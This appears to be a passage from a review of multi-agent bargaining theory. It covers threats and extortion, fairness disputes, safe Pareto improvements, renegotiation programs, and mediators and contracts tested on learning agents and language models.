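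Agents that can prove their private information may choose to do so. The seller with the highest cost gains by proving it, because this justifies a high price. Buyers then take silence as a sign of a lower cost, so the seller with the next highest cost proves its cost too, and so on. But a seller that reveals its cost also invites an offer barely above it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a remedy from DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in which an agent reveals private information only if it is guaranteed that doing so won't worsen its outcome. They show that this can create new efficient equilibria.

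*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such guarantees would require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. According to *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), verifiable evidence can distinguish a seller's real restraint from empty promises, but only within a clearly defined boundary. For example, a proof that one pricing agent ignored what it learned about a buyer wouldn't cover a second agent that the same seller runs.

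Early tests with language models suggest that better information alone does not reliably improve bargaining. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over a single good with costs and values between 20 and 100. They told some pairs only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, and told others the exact cost and value. They scored each bargain from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an equal split. The exact figures raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered that of xAI's Grok 4.7 from 0.71 to 0.17. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a verification layer between negotiating agents made results less variable, but its effect on average efficiency was less clear.

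### Threats

A right to refuse guarantees a party its default payoff, so another party can gain by making that default worse. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to parties that can threaten each other. Each party first commits to a threat that it must carry out if they fail to agree. Each then learns the other's threat and names the payoff it demands. If some deal meets both demands, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both carry out their threats. The parties end up at the Nash solution, with the threatened outcome as the default.

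Suppose Alice and Bob have 5 each, and a deal would give them 12 to divide. With the status quo as the default, the Nash solution is (6, 6). Now suppose Alice can commit to an action that would leave her with 4 and Bob with 0 if they reach no deal. Both must gain equally over this new default, so the Nash solution becomes (8, 4). Bob can refuse, but he would then have 0. If he accepts, he gets 4, which is 1 less than he had under the status quo.

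In this example Alice receives 6 plus half the difference between the two threatened payoffs. A threat therefore benefits her whenever carrying it out would hurt Bob more than her. Even a threat that would leave her with 1 and Bob with 0 gets her 6.5. If Bob can respond by threatening to take 3 from Alice while losing 1 himself, carrying out his threat and Alice's original threat would leave them at (1, −1), and the deal becomes (7, 5). Bob gets back his original 5, but he would have had 6 if neither could make threats.

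Nobody carries out a threat in Nash's model, because both sides know exactly what will happen. When the sides have private information, they may misjudge each other and carry out threats that do real damage.

The model also assumes that threats are binding. Otherwise, if Bob refused, Alice would prefer not to carry out her threat, because doing so would lower Alice's payoff by 1 and gain her nothing. An agent that can publish unchangeable code can bind itself to the threat, and an agent with many partners may gain by carrying it out. Suppose Alice expects to make the same demand of twenty others. Punishing Bob leaves her with 4, when an equal deal would have given her 6. If seeing this persuades two more partners to give her 8 instead of 6, she gains 4 from them, which is more than the 2 she lost with Bob.

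One response is to ban threats and calculate every deal from the default that would have held without them, which requires someone to decide which demands are threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same payoff structure, since in both cases an agreement leaves the two parties better off than the worst case.

Armstrong, who uses the default outcome to distinguish threats from offers, points out in *Extortion and trade negotiations* that ordinary negotiators routinely threaten to walk away. In extortion, carrying out the threat would leave the victim worse off than the default and would also hurt the extorter. The extorter makes the threat only to force a surrender, which the victim likes less than the default. Alice's threat against Bob is extortion by this description if the default is (5, 5), but a generous offer if the default is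 (4, 0).

Armstrong's examples show how hard it is to settle on a default. In the Cuban missile crisis, Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet Union thought any country could station missiles with its allies, as the United States had done in Turkey. A union may treat last year's pay as the default, while managers in a declining industry treat profitability as the default. A photographer who sells compromising pictures back to a couple looks like a blackmailer, but perhaps less so if they wandered into his shot by accident and he charges a reasonable fee for suppressing the pictures. If two people will die unless they trade food for water, it's odd to call death the default when neither would let that happen.

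An alternative test is whether the target would be better off if everyone knew that it never gave in. Bob would be, because Alice would have no reason to threaten him, whereas nobody benefits from a reputation for refusing good trades. This test works well in clear cases, but it requires knowing what the other side would otherwise have done. For example, if the photographer would have sold his pictures to a newspaper, a couple known for never paying would be worse off.

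Armstrong concludes that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it. That may be true of agents that meet under established rules, but the conclusion is less reassuring when agents can acquire the means to do harm before anyone sets the default. A designer can also try to give an agent a surrogate goal, so that threats are directed at something the principal doesn't care about.

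### Disagreement about what is fair

Even without threats or secrets, two parties may disagree about how to divide the gains. A party that accepts anything above its default invites offers barely above it, while one that insists on its own idea of fairness loses every deal with someone who sincerely disagrees about what is fair. As a compromise, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it.

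Suppose Bob thinks a fair deal would give him and Alice 10 each, and Alice offers a deal worth 15 to her and 4 to him. If he accepts with probability 2/3, she expects 10, the same as from a fair offer. So he accepts with probability slightly below 2/3, which makes her expect less than she would from a fair offer.

| Alice's offer (Alice, Bob) | Bob accepts with probability | Alice expects | Bob expects |
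|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 11, 9 | just under 91% | just under 10 | about 8.2 |
| 15, 4 | just under 67% | just under 10 | about 2.7 |
| 19, 1 | just under 53% | just under 10 | about 0.5 |

If Alice knows Bob's policy, she does best by offering him 10. If she makes the unfair offer anyway, he still gets 2.7 on average, where a strict refuser would get nothing. But there is then a one-in-three chance that they lose a deal that would have benefited both, so their expected joint gain is about 12.7, compared with 20 from the fair deal. If Bob's policy had no influence on what Alice offered, he would have done better to accept the 4.

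Less is lost when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In the tariff negotiation, the Nash solution gives the European Union 0.67 and the candidate country 0.58, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each 0.62. If the Union's agent offers the Nash deal and the candidate's agent considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal fair, the candidate's agent accepts about 93% of the time. The other 7% of the time, the agents reach no agreement, even though both followed respectable rules.

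A variant wastes less by giving each party the payoff that the other considers fair for it, here 0.62 for the Union and 0.58 for the candidate. But a party's own claim then affects only the other side's payoff. The Union could declare that a fair deal gives the candidate 0.22 and still receive 0.62 itself. In Yudkowsky's version, a party receives less the further it insists on moving from the other side's idea of fairness.

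The calculation works only if Bob knows what the deal is worth to Alice. If she persuades him that it is worth 12 to her instead of 15, he accepts 83% of the time and her expected gain is 12.5, so she benefits from lying, as she would against a fixed bargaining rule. She also loses little from Bob's refusals if she can take the same offer to another buyer after each one. Finally, Bob needs a prior idea of what is fair, because he could use the same method to defend a greedy demand.

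Randomised refusal can also deter threats. When Alice demands (8, 4) and threatens (4, 0), Bob can give in slightly less than half the time. Her expected payoff is then just under 6, so she does better by proposing (6, 6). But if she has already committed and can't back down, Bob expects only about 2, half of what he would get by always giving in. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, if each player's fair payoff is 3, a player who faces an opponent committed to daring would swerve just under six times in seven, and otherwise both would crash and get −9 each.

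Bob's policy therefore protects him only if Alice learns of it before she commits, but she has the same reason to commit before she learns of his policy. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments might lock in incompatible demands, and it studies further commitments that would limit the damage. If Alice's program accepts no less than 8 of the 12 units and Bob's accepts no less than 6, no deal is acceptable to both programs, even though Alice and Bob may have meant only to protect themselves.

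## Theorems on commitments that leave nobody below the default

When two programs make incompatible demands, both owners would gain from avoiding the conflict. But as in the game of Chicken, they may not find a deal that both consider an improvement, because each expects to win. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim it by making an announcement or sending its navy.

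| First country's choice | Second country announces | Second country sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Send navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Suppose each country expects to send its navy while the other only makes an announcement. Each then expects a payoff of 5, and no agreement can give both that much. Even with some options that the table leaves out, an equal deal gives each at most 3.5. So neither signs, and if both act on their forecasts and send their navies, each gets −10.

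A safe Pareto improvement avoids the argument about forecasts by improving every outcome that might occur. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who hold a lottery for a territory they would otherwise fight over. Each party is as likely to win the lottery as it would be to win the war. If the territory is worth 100, the stronger side would win 70% of the time, and fighting costs each side 30, then war is worth 40 to the stronger side and 0 to the weaker, while the lottery is worth 70 and 30.

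The lottery's odds don't depend on who deserves the territory. Even if the territory had always belonged to the weaker side, that side would have only a 30% chance of keeping it. A safe Pareto improvement guarantees that nobody does worse than in the default outcome, however unjust that outcome was.

### The definition and its two assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in a setting where principals have representatives who, by default, play the game as well as they can. The principals can instead agree to give their representatives different instructions, for instance to ignore some actions and score the remaining outcomes with a different utility function.

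A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if every player does at least as well in it under every pattern of play that fits the assumptions, and someone does better under at least one such pattern. A pattern of play specifies how these players would play every possible game, and nobody knows which pattern is the actual one.

Without assumptions about how different games relate, almost nothing would meet this definition, since players might behave sensibly in one game and disastrously in the next. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two:

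- Players never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Deleting such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. After a deletion, other actions may become dominated, and the players drop those too.
- Players play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if their actions match up one to one, and each player's payoffs in one game are its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

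The second assumption relies on the fact that rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that maximises expected utility, but less so for people, or for any agent whose choices depend on the wording of the options.

A contract negotiation illustrates both assumptions. Alice and Bob each make a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, can also hide loopholes in the fine print, which benefits her whatever Bob does. Bob expects this and insists on a simple contract, which limits the loopholes but also removes flexibility that both value. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist on a simple contract.

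With Sauerberg and Oesterheld's numbers, the promise raises both payoffs by exactly 1, whatever Alice and Bob demand. If both make medium demands, they get (5, 5) instead of (4, 4). If both make high demands, the result is still bad, but they get (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). Alice and Bob can therefore agree on the promise without agreeing on who would have won the negotiation.

### Chicken with an extra way to lose

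In a follow-up paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an action to the game of Chicken. Alice can dare or swerve, while Bob can dare, swerve or concede.

| Alice's choice | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Bob never concedes by default, because conceding gives him 0 and swerving gives him at least 1. The first assumption therefore rules out conceding and leaves ordinary Chicken. Yet conceding produces the largest total payoff in the game, 8, and the two could share it if Bob could trust Alice to pay him.

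Alice and Bob use what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and then both reveal their words. The words have an effect only because the two have already signed a contract that specifies, for each pair of words, what they will do in the real game and who will pay whom.

| Words (Alice, Bob) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the contract requires |
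|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, Alice pays Bob 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, Alice pays Bob 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Alice dares, Bob concedes, Alice pays Bob 4 |

In the second row, Alice dares and Bob concedes, which gives her 8 and him 0, and her payment of 3 changes this to (5, 3). Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, which therefore has the same structure as Chicken. By the second assumption, Alice and Bob then write down whatever they would have done, and nobody does worse in any row.

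The contract keeps a crash, even though the two could agree to share 8 whatever they write, because a milder crash makes daring more attractive. In the original game, daring is the better choice if the other player dares less than one time in six. The threshold is the same under the contract, where a crash has a payoff of −2, because the other payoffs have moved closer together as well. If the contract instead gave (0, 0) after two dares and left the other rows unchanged, the threshold would rise to one in four. A player who would have swerved might then dare, and someone could end up worse off.

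In the table, if Alice would have dared while Bob swerved, the contract still gives her 5 and gives him 3 instead of 1, so only Bob gains, though he still gets less than Alice. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, sees it as a strength that typical safe Pareto improvements don't change the parties' bargaining power. Each party makes the same demands as before, so conflict doesn't become more likely and neither party becomes easier to exploit. The parties also don't have to agree on what is fair, since everyone gains whatever the original strategies were. But a party whose poor default comes from a threat, as in Nash's model, gets no protection against the threat itself.

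The contract must also be binding, because once Bob has conceded, Alice holds 8 and would rather not pay. A court or concern for her reputation could make her pay, since anyone can see whether she did. The parties also need a lottery that both can check, such as a cryptographic coin toss. Giving a representative a new utility function is harder to enforce, because the other side must verify how the representative decides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld designed token games partly to avoid this requirement, since the original parties can play the token game themselves without letting anyone inspect how they decide.

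Payments aren't always necessary. In the seaway dispute, each country could also claim the other's established waters, though the international outrage normally makes this a mistake. If both do so and only one sends its navy, the payoffs are 8 and −1, a total of 7, which is higher than for any outcome in the smaller table. By mixing these unequal outcomes in the right proportions, the countries can turn every payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The payoff from two naval claims rises from −10 to −4, while a country that would have won 5 still gets 5.

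### When no improvement exists

Ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, has no such token game. The outcomes (5, 1) and (1, 5) are Pareto optimal and either might occur, so the new game must leave their payoffs unchanged. Alice's new payoffs must be a straight-line function of her old ones, and a straight line that leaves both 5 and 1 unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged.

Dominated actions help by adding better outcomes that the players would never reach by default. If a game has no dominated actions, every outcome might occur, including the Pareto optimal ones, so there is often no room for improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three further kinds of commitment that make more improvements possible.

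One such commitment is to burn utility, which means destroying some of one's own payoff. This can preserve the structure of a game when the only way to help one player would help the other too much. In one example, an outcome is worth 4 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and the new game needs to make it worth 5 to Alice and still 0 to Bob. The players can reach (5, 5) by using dominated actions, so Bob commits to burn his 5. If he kept it, the outcome would become more attractive to him relative to the others, and the new game would have a different structure.

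In a two-player game, burning allows an improvement if no outcome that might occur is Pareto optimal. It also allows one if exactly one pair of payoffs that might occur is Pareto optimal, that pair gives one player the highest payoff they might get, and that player might also get a different payoff. But if an ordinary token game offers no improvement, burning can benefit only one of the players.

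If the players can pay each other, the total payoff is the only limit on what a contract can promise, because they can divide any total as they like. If no outcome that might occur has the largest total in the game, the players can always find an improvement by sharing the difference. If some outcomes that might occur have the largest total, an improvement exists only if some player gets the same payoff in all of them. That payoff must also be the highest or lowest that the player might get, but not the only one.

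Suppose we change ordinary Chicken so that Alice gets 6 instead of 5 when she dares and Bob swerves. This is now the only outcome whose payoffs total 7. If Alice writes "swerve" and Bob writes "dare", the contract can have Alice dare and Bob swerve in the real game, and then have Alice pay Bob 4. Alice then gets 2 instead of 1, and Bob still gets 5. Each of Alice's payoffs v becomes 0.8v + 1.2, and Bob's stay the same.

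Bob has no reason to sign this contract. Alice can't pay him to sign either, because she would then get less than 6 in the outcome where she would otherwise get 6, and the contract would no longer be safe for her. The result also assumes that the players can transfer utility without loss and never run out of money.

### Selling the crash to an outsider

An outsider can make an improvement possible even in ordinary Chicken, where every outcome except the crash has a total payoff of 6. Alice and Bob create a security, a financial contract that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. They then swerve in the real game whatever they wrote, and make payments that reproduce the original payoffs. If both wrote "dare", they get 3 each by swerving and pay 12 each to the holder, which leaves them at −9. This is as bad for Alice and Bob as the crash, but the holder receives the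 24 that a crash would have destroyed.

The players sell the security before they play and split the proceeds. Any buyer who thinks both players might dare should pay something for it, and each player gains half the price whatever happens afterwards. In the equilibrium where each player dares one time in six, the security is worth 24/36, or 2/3. At that price, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game can provide.

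In general, this method fails only if every outcome that might occur has the same total and no dominated action leads to a larger total. It also needs a buyer whose beliefs allow for every outcome the players might reach.

The buyer is making a bet and isn't guaranteed anything. The buyer also profits from conflict, so must have no influence over how Alice and Bob play. Alice and Bob must not have committed to any strategy before the sale, because a promise to dare would raise the price. They can also infer from the price what the buyer expects them to do, which might change how they play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price hidden in escrow until after the game. If nobody wants to estimate the probability of a crash, two pairs of players in separate games can swap securities. Each pair then receives whatever the other pair would have wasted.

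### How often random games allow an improvement

To find out how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 actions to 9 by 9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. As a baseline, they checked whether the players could agree on a single outcome, or a single lottery, that was at least as good for both as anything that might otherwise happen. These are the rates across all sizes:

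| Commitment | An improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 13.3% |
| New instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% |
| New instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |

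Payments raise the success rate of token games from 9% to 46%, by far the largest effect in the test. Most of the increase comes from games like the modified Chicken, where only one player can gain, but the share of games in which both can gain also rises, from 8% to 13%. Assuming every outcome that might occur is equally likely, the average gain in total payoff grows from 0.046 to 0.151.

If the players also rule out any action that is worse than some random mixture of others, the rate rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for ordinary token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% with payments. Drawing the payoffs from a bell curve instead gave similar results.

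Random payoffs are a neutral way to compare methods, but they don't indicate how often real disputes allow an improvement, because real disputes tend to be more structured. The contract negotiation allows an improvement because Alice has a tempting option that leaves both sides worse off. The seaway dispute allows one because the countries have options that neither would normally use but that can produce a larger total payoff when both do.

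Sauerberg and Oesterheld left outside buyers out of the test because they had already proved that this method works in nearly all games. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, quickly finds the best token game, with or without payments. Finding new instructions for representatives is much harder in principle, but an ordinary search was fast enough for games of these sizes.

### Choosing among improvements

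If a game allows one safe Pareto improvement, it often allows many, and the parties may disagree about which to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the selection problem. In Chicken with the option to concede, Alice and Bob could adopt a contract that turns each payoff v into v + 1 or one that turns it into 0.5v + 2.5. Both contracts are safe, but the first gives a higher payoff when v is above 3 and the second when v is below 3.

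| Original payoff | Gain under 0.5v + 2.5 | Gain under v + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

A player who is confident of getting 5 prefers v + 1, while one who fears a crash prefers the other contract. The parties' forecasts therefore matter again, as does any reason to misrepresent them. Payments also create a dispute over how to divide the gains. Instead of each party gaining 1 in every outcome, Alice could gain 2 and Bob nothing, or the reverse, and either split would also be safe.

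Less is at stake in this second argument than in the first. If Alice and Bob fail to choose a contract, they play the original game, which neither was guaranteed to avoid. But that game may end in a crash that any of the contracts would have made less severe.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in their random token games, both players could gain but preferred different improvements in 3.2% of games without payments and 8.4% with them. In those cases, giving one player its favourite improvement gave the other an average of 15% of its own best possible gain without payments and 9% with them. A compromise chosen by the Nash solution gave each player an average of 68% of its best possible gain without payments and 62% with them.

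Instructions to representatives cause fewer disputes. Without payments, the players wanted different improvements in 0.2% of games, and the one who gave way received 46% of its best gain. With payments, those figures were 7.4% and 7%. The comparison assumes that both players know how much each improvement is worth to each of them, so it leaves out the problem of hidden forecasts.

### Programs that renegotiate

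DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for a guarantee that doesn't require the parties to agree on an improvement beforehand. Each party independently submits a program that can read the other's code. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, if everyone adopts the strategies they found, each player does at least as well as in its least preferred trade outcome.

In the main example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals, Alice and Bob. The first slot is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal thinks the other's program will probably give in to a program that never does. Each then submits a program that always insists on that principal's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.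 Letting the programs read each other's code doesn't prevent this, because each principal chose a program before seeing the other's.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it follows its owner's default program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. It looks up which better outcome, if any, its owner would accept in place of that result.
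4. If both programs name the same better outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Alice and Bob could both fall back on the third slot when they would otherwise fail to meet. But if Alice's program names the third slot and Bob's names a coin toss between the first two, they still have no agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule chooses an outcome that is Pareto optimal within the overlap.

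The guarantee comes from the outcomes each program adds to its set. In ordinary Chicken, each player gets 1 from their worst Pareto optimal outcome. If the default is a crash, Alice's program adds every feasible outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and her at least 1, up to her favourite, (5, 1). Bob's program does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome both programs add is (1, 1), so even if Alice and Bob are both as stubborn as possible, they get 1 each instead of −9.

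A Chicken player can already secure a payoff of 1 by swerving. With the renegotiation programs, she can demand 5 and still be sure of at least 1. As DiGiovanni writes in his research agenda, no agent does worse than if it had "fully conceded to the others' demands".

### Why each party would join

Adding these outcomes shouldn't make Alice worse off, because they never give her less than she would have got, and they raise Bob's payoff only as far as his minimum of 1. If Bob's program rejects them all, nothing changes. If it accepts some of them and there was no agreement before, both players do at least as well as before. If there was already an agreement, the selection rule must not choose anything worse for either player just because the programs have added outcomes that both players like at least as much.

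This works only if Alice's program takes Bob's into account. Suppose her program and one version of Bob's would have settled on (2, 0). If her program always added (1, 1), the selection rule might choose (1, 1) instead, and she would lose 1. A program that first works out the expected settlement can add (2, 1) and outcomes that are even better for her.

She also has a reason not to add more. If her program offered (3, 3) after a crash, Bob could remove (5, 1) from his own set and wait for the better offer. The guarantee therefore stops at each player's minimum. Further rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues construct a case in which each player expects a generous offer in the last round and so concedes almost nothing before then. Both players gain in every round but still finish barely above the minimum.

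The argument holds even when players are wrong about each other, which makes it more useful than results that assume everyone correctly predicts everyone else's strategy. But it shows only that Alice expects to do no worse by joining. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent player will choose the program that accepts more outcomes. They also assume that the programs can read each other perfectly, that everyone knows all the payoffs, and that nobody learns of another's commitment before making their own.

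The most doubtful assumption is that Bob won't respond to Alice's offer by bargaining harder. In Chicken, if Bob can count on a fallback of (1, 1), he never does worse by daring than by swerving. If Alice dares, he gets 1 either way. If she swerves, he gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving. But if Alice was going to swerve, his daring lowers her payoff from 3 to 1. The token game avoids this problem by keeping a crash just as bad relative to the other outcomes.

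DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that Bob has no reason to punish Alice for adding outcomes that give him nothing extra at her expense. But in his later research agenda, DiGiovanni writes that the algorithm "should be reworked" because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. He suggests offering it only to a program that wouldn't bargain harder against those who make the offer, so that Bob would lose the fallback if he took advantage of it.

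To apply that condition, Alice's program must verify what Bob's would have demanded if she had not offered a fallback. It might do this by reading his code, but his demand may already reflect what he expected her to do. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would stay out. Its code meets the condition, even though the agent demands more because it expected a less damaging conflict. DiGiovanni leaves open whether a party should insist on the stricter condition that the demand be the same as if the agent had expected no fallback.

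## Tests of guarantees built into agents

The renegotiation programs are a theoretical design. Other researchers have implemented simpler protections in working agents, either by offering them a mediator or by changing an agent's objective.

### The Pareto Mediator

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, let each agent in a game hand its move to a mediator. Every agent submits the move it would make by itself, and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator then looks for better moves for the agents that delegated, by solving this problem:

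maximise the sum of uᵢ(s′) over all delegating agents i,
subject to uᵢ(s′) ≥ uᵢ(s) for each of them.

Here s is the set of moves the agents submitted, and s′ is the set they end up playing. Agents that didn't delegate keep their own moves. The mediator maximises a sum, as Armstrong's rule does, but only among outcomes that give each member at least what it would have got if nobody had delegated.

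In the Prisoner's Dilemma that McAleer and colleagues use, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator has both cooperate, so each gets 2 instead of 1. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because no other outcome would give the defector 3. Each agent therefore does best to submit "defect" and delegate.

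Earlier proposals relied on what McAleer and colleagues call a Punishing Mediator. If anyone stays out, it uses the members' moves to hurt the outsiders as much as possible. If everyone joins, it maximises the total payoff, regardless of what each agent gets. In Treutlein's example, where player 1 loses 1 so that player 2 can gain 3, a Punishing Mediator would impose that loss if both joined. The Pareto Mediator would leave both at 0.

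With two players, delegating a move never gives a player a lower payoff than making the same move independently. If only one player delegates, nothing changes, and if both do, the constraint protects them both. McAleer and colleagues also proved that when both players delegate in a pure equilibrium (one without randomising), their total payoff is at least as high as in any pure equilibrium of the original game.

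These results don't ensure that each player is at least as well off as it would be without the mediator, because having a mediator can change which moves the players submit. In the earlier version of Chicken, if the mediator picks (3, 3) when several permitted outcomes have the same total, it replaces the crash with (3, 3) when both players delegate and submit "dare". Daring is now safe, so a player who would have swerved dares instead, and an opponent who would have got 5 gets 3. The constraint still holds, because it compares 3 with the −9 of a crash.

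### What learning agents did with it

McAleer and colleagues tested both mediators on agents that learn by trial and error. In games with random payoffs, the Punishing Mediator did as well as the Pareto Mediator only with two players and two moves each. It fell further behind as the number of players or moves grew, and in games with many moves very few agents delegated to it. An agent that delegates before the others do has to help punish them, which often lowers its own payoff.

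In another test, simulated diners booked tables at 300 restaurants through a platform that predicted their tastes from Yelp ratings. When the predictions were correct, the Pareto Mediator achieved almost the same total utility as a central planner that assigned every table. McAleer and colleagues then gave the diners strong private tastes that the platform couldn't see. The mediator's constraint was now based on the wrong utilities, but diners could refuse its assignments and keep their own bookings, which limited the damage. Total utility was much higher than under the planner and still higher than with no mediator.

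The last test used Cleanup, a video game in which two agents eat apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and both the average reward and the lower of the two rewards rose well above their levels in the original game. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator, which left the average about the same and made the lower reward much worse.

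In Cleanup, however, the "Pareto Mediator" ran a joint policy that McAleer and colleagues had trained beforehand to maximise total reward. That policy did not enforce the constraint for each agent. Both agents probably gained because the game is symmetric, so this result is weak evidence for the constraint.

### Free riders

The Pareto Mediator's constraint covers only the agents that delegate. If two delegating sellers would both gain by undercutting a third that acts for itself, the mediator will have them do so. Agents that don't delegate can also benefit at the expense of those that do, and with more than two players an agent may do better by not delegating.

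*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes three agents that can each contribute 1 unit to a common fund. The fund doubles in value, and all three share it equally. If nobody contributes, each gains 0, and if all contribute, each gains 1. If a mediator that maximises its members' total has only two members, it has both contribute. Each member then gains 1/3, while the outsider gains 4/3. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

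Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator with two constraints to prevent this:

- An agent that joins should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
- An agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by joining.

In the three-agent game, the best such mediator has two members contribute only 75% of the time. The members then gain 0.25 each on average and the outsider gains 1, so the outsider no longer benefits from staying out. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77% of the time when it had two members.

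The table gives average rewards on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everyone does.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises members' total | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With 25 agents, 12% joined the unconstrained mediator and 93% joined the constrained one. A promise that members won't lose may therefore be of little use in a large group unless the mediator also removes the advantage of staying out. Removing that advantage leaves outsiders worse off, but Ivanov and colleagues say this isn't punishment, since members only cooperate less often when the group is incomplete.

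During training, the constrained mediator gives more weight to an agent's reward when that agent would do better by leaving. In effect, it maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards and adjusts the weights until no agent would do better by leaving. It searches for the deal and the weights together, whereas Wei Dai suggested choosing an acceptable deal first. The method satisfies its constraints only approximately, and on average over the groups that might form.

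The guarantee is looser still when agents commit for longer, because each agent has to benefit only over the whole commitment and may lose in some steps. In a repeated version with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved 0.478 when agents could leave after every step and 0.986 when they joined for ten steps at a time. As in Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, giving up the right to refuse each deal can increase everyone's expected overall gain.

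Ivanov and colleagues chose these very simple games because the best policy was already known. The tests show that selfish learning agents will join a mediator that makes joining worthwhile, but not that a mediator could find good policies in a complicated setting.

### Contracts

Agents can agree to transfer reward to each other instead of giving a mediator control over their moves. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents voluntarily accept binding contracts that specify when these transfers happen. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to socially optimal behaviour. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no agent would gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. They also developed a training method that reached high total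 rewards in several social dilemmas, games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone would gain from cooperation.

Contracts that only transfer rewards are also easier to write. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) points out that a contract over actions may have to specify what every agent does in every possible situation, and that someone then has to enforce it.

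Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that some forms of contract can produce a socially optimal total that is divided very unequally. Their experiments with language models also produced uneven results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. In some runs the models proposed mediators or payment contracts, voted on them, and then played under the winning proposal, though they could still decline to delegate to the mediator or reject the contract.

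The models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is what each player gets if all defect and 1 is what each gets if all cooperate. They scored 0.59 when they played repeatedly against the same partner. They scored only 0.23 and 0.32 under two versions of a reputation system, in which they met new partners and saw those partners' records.

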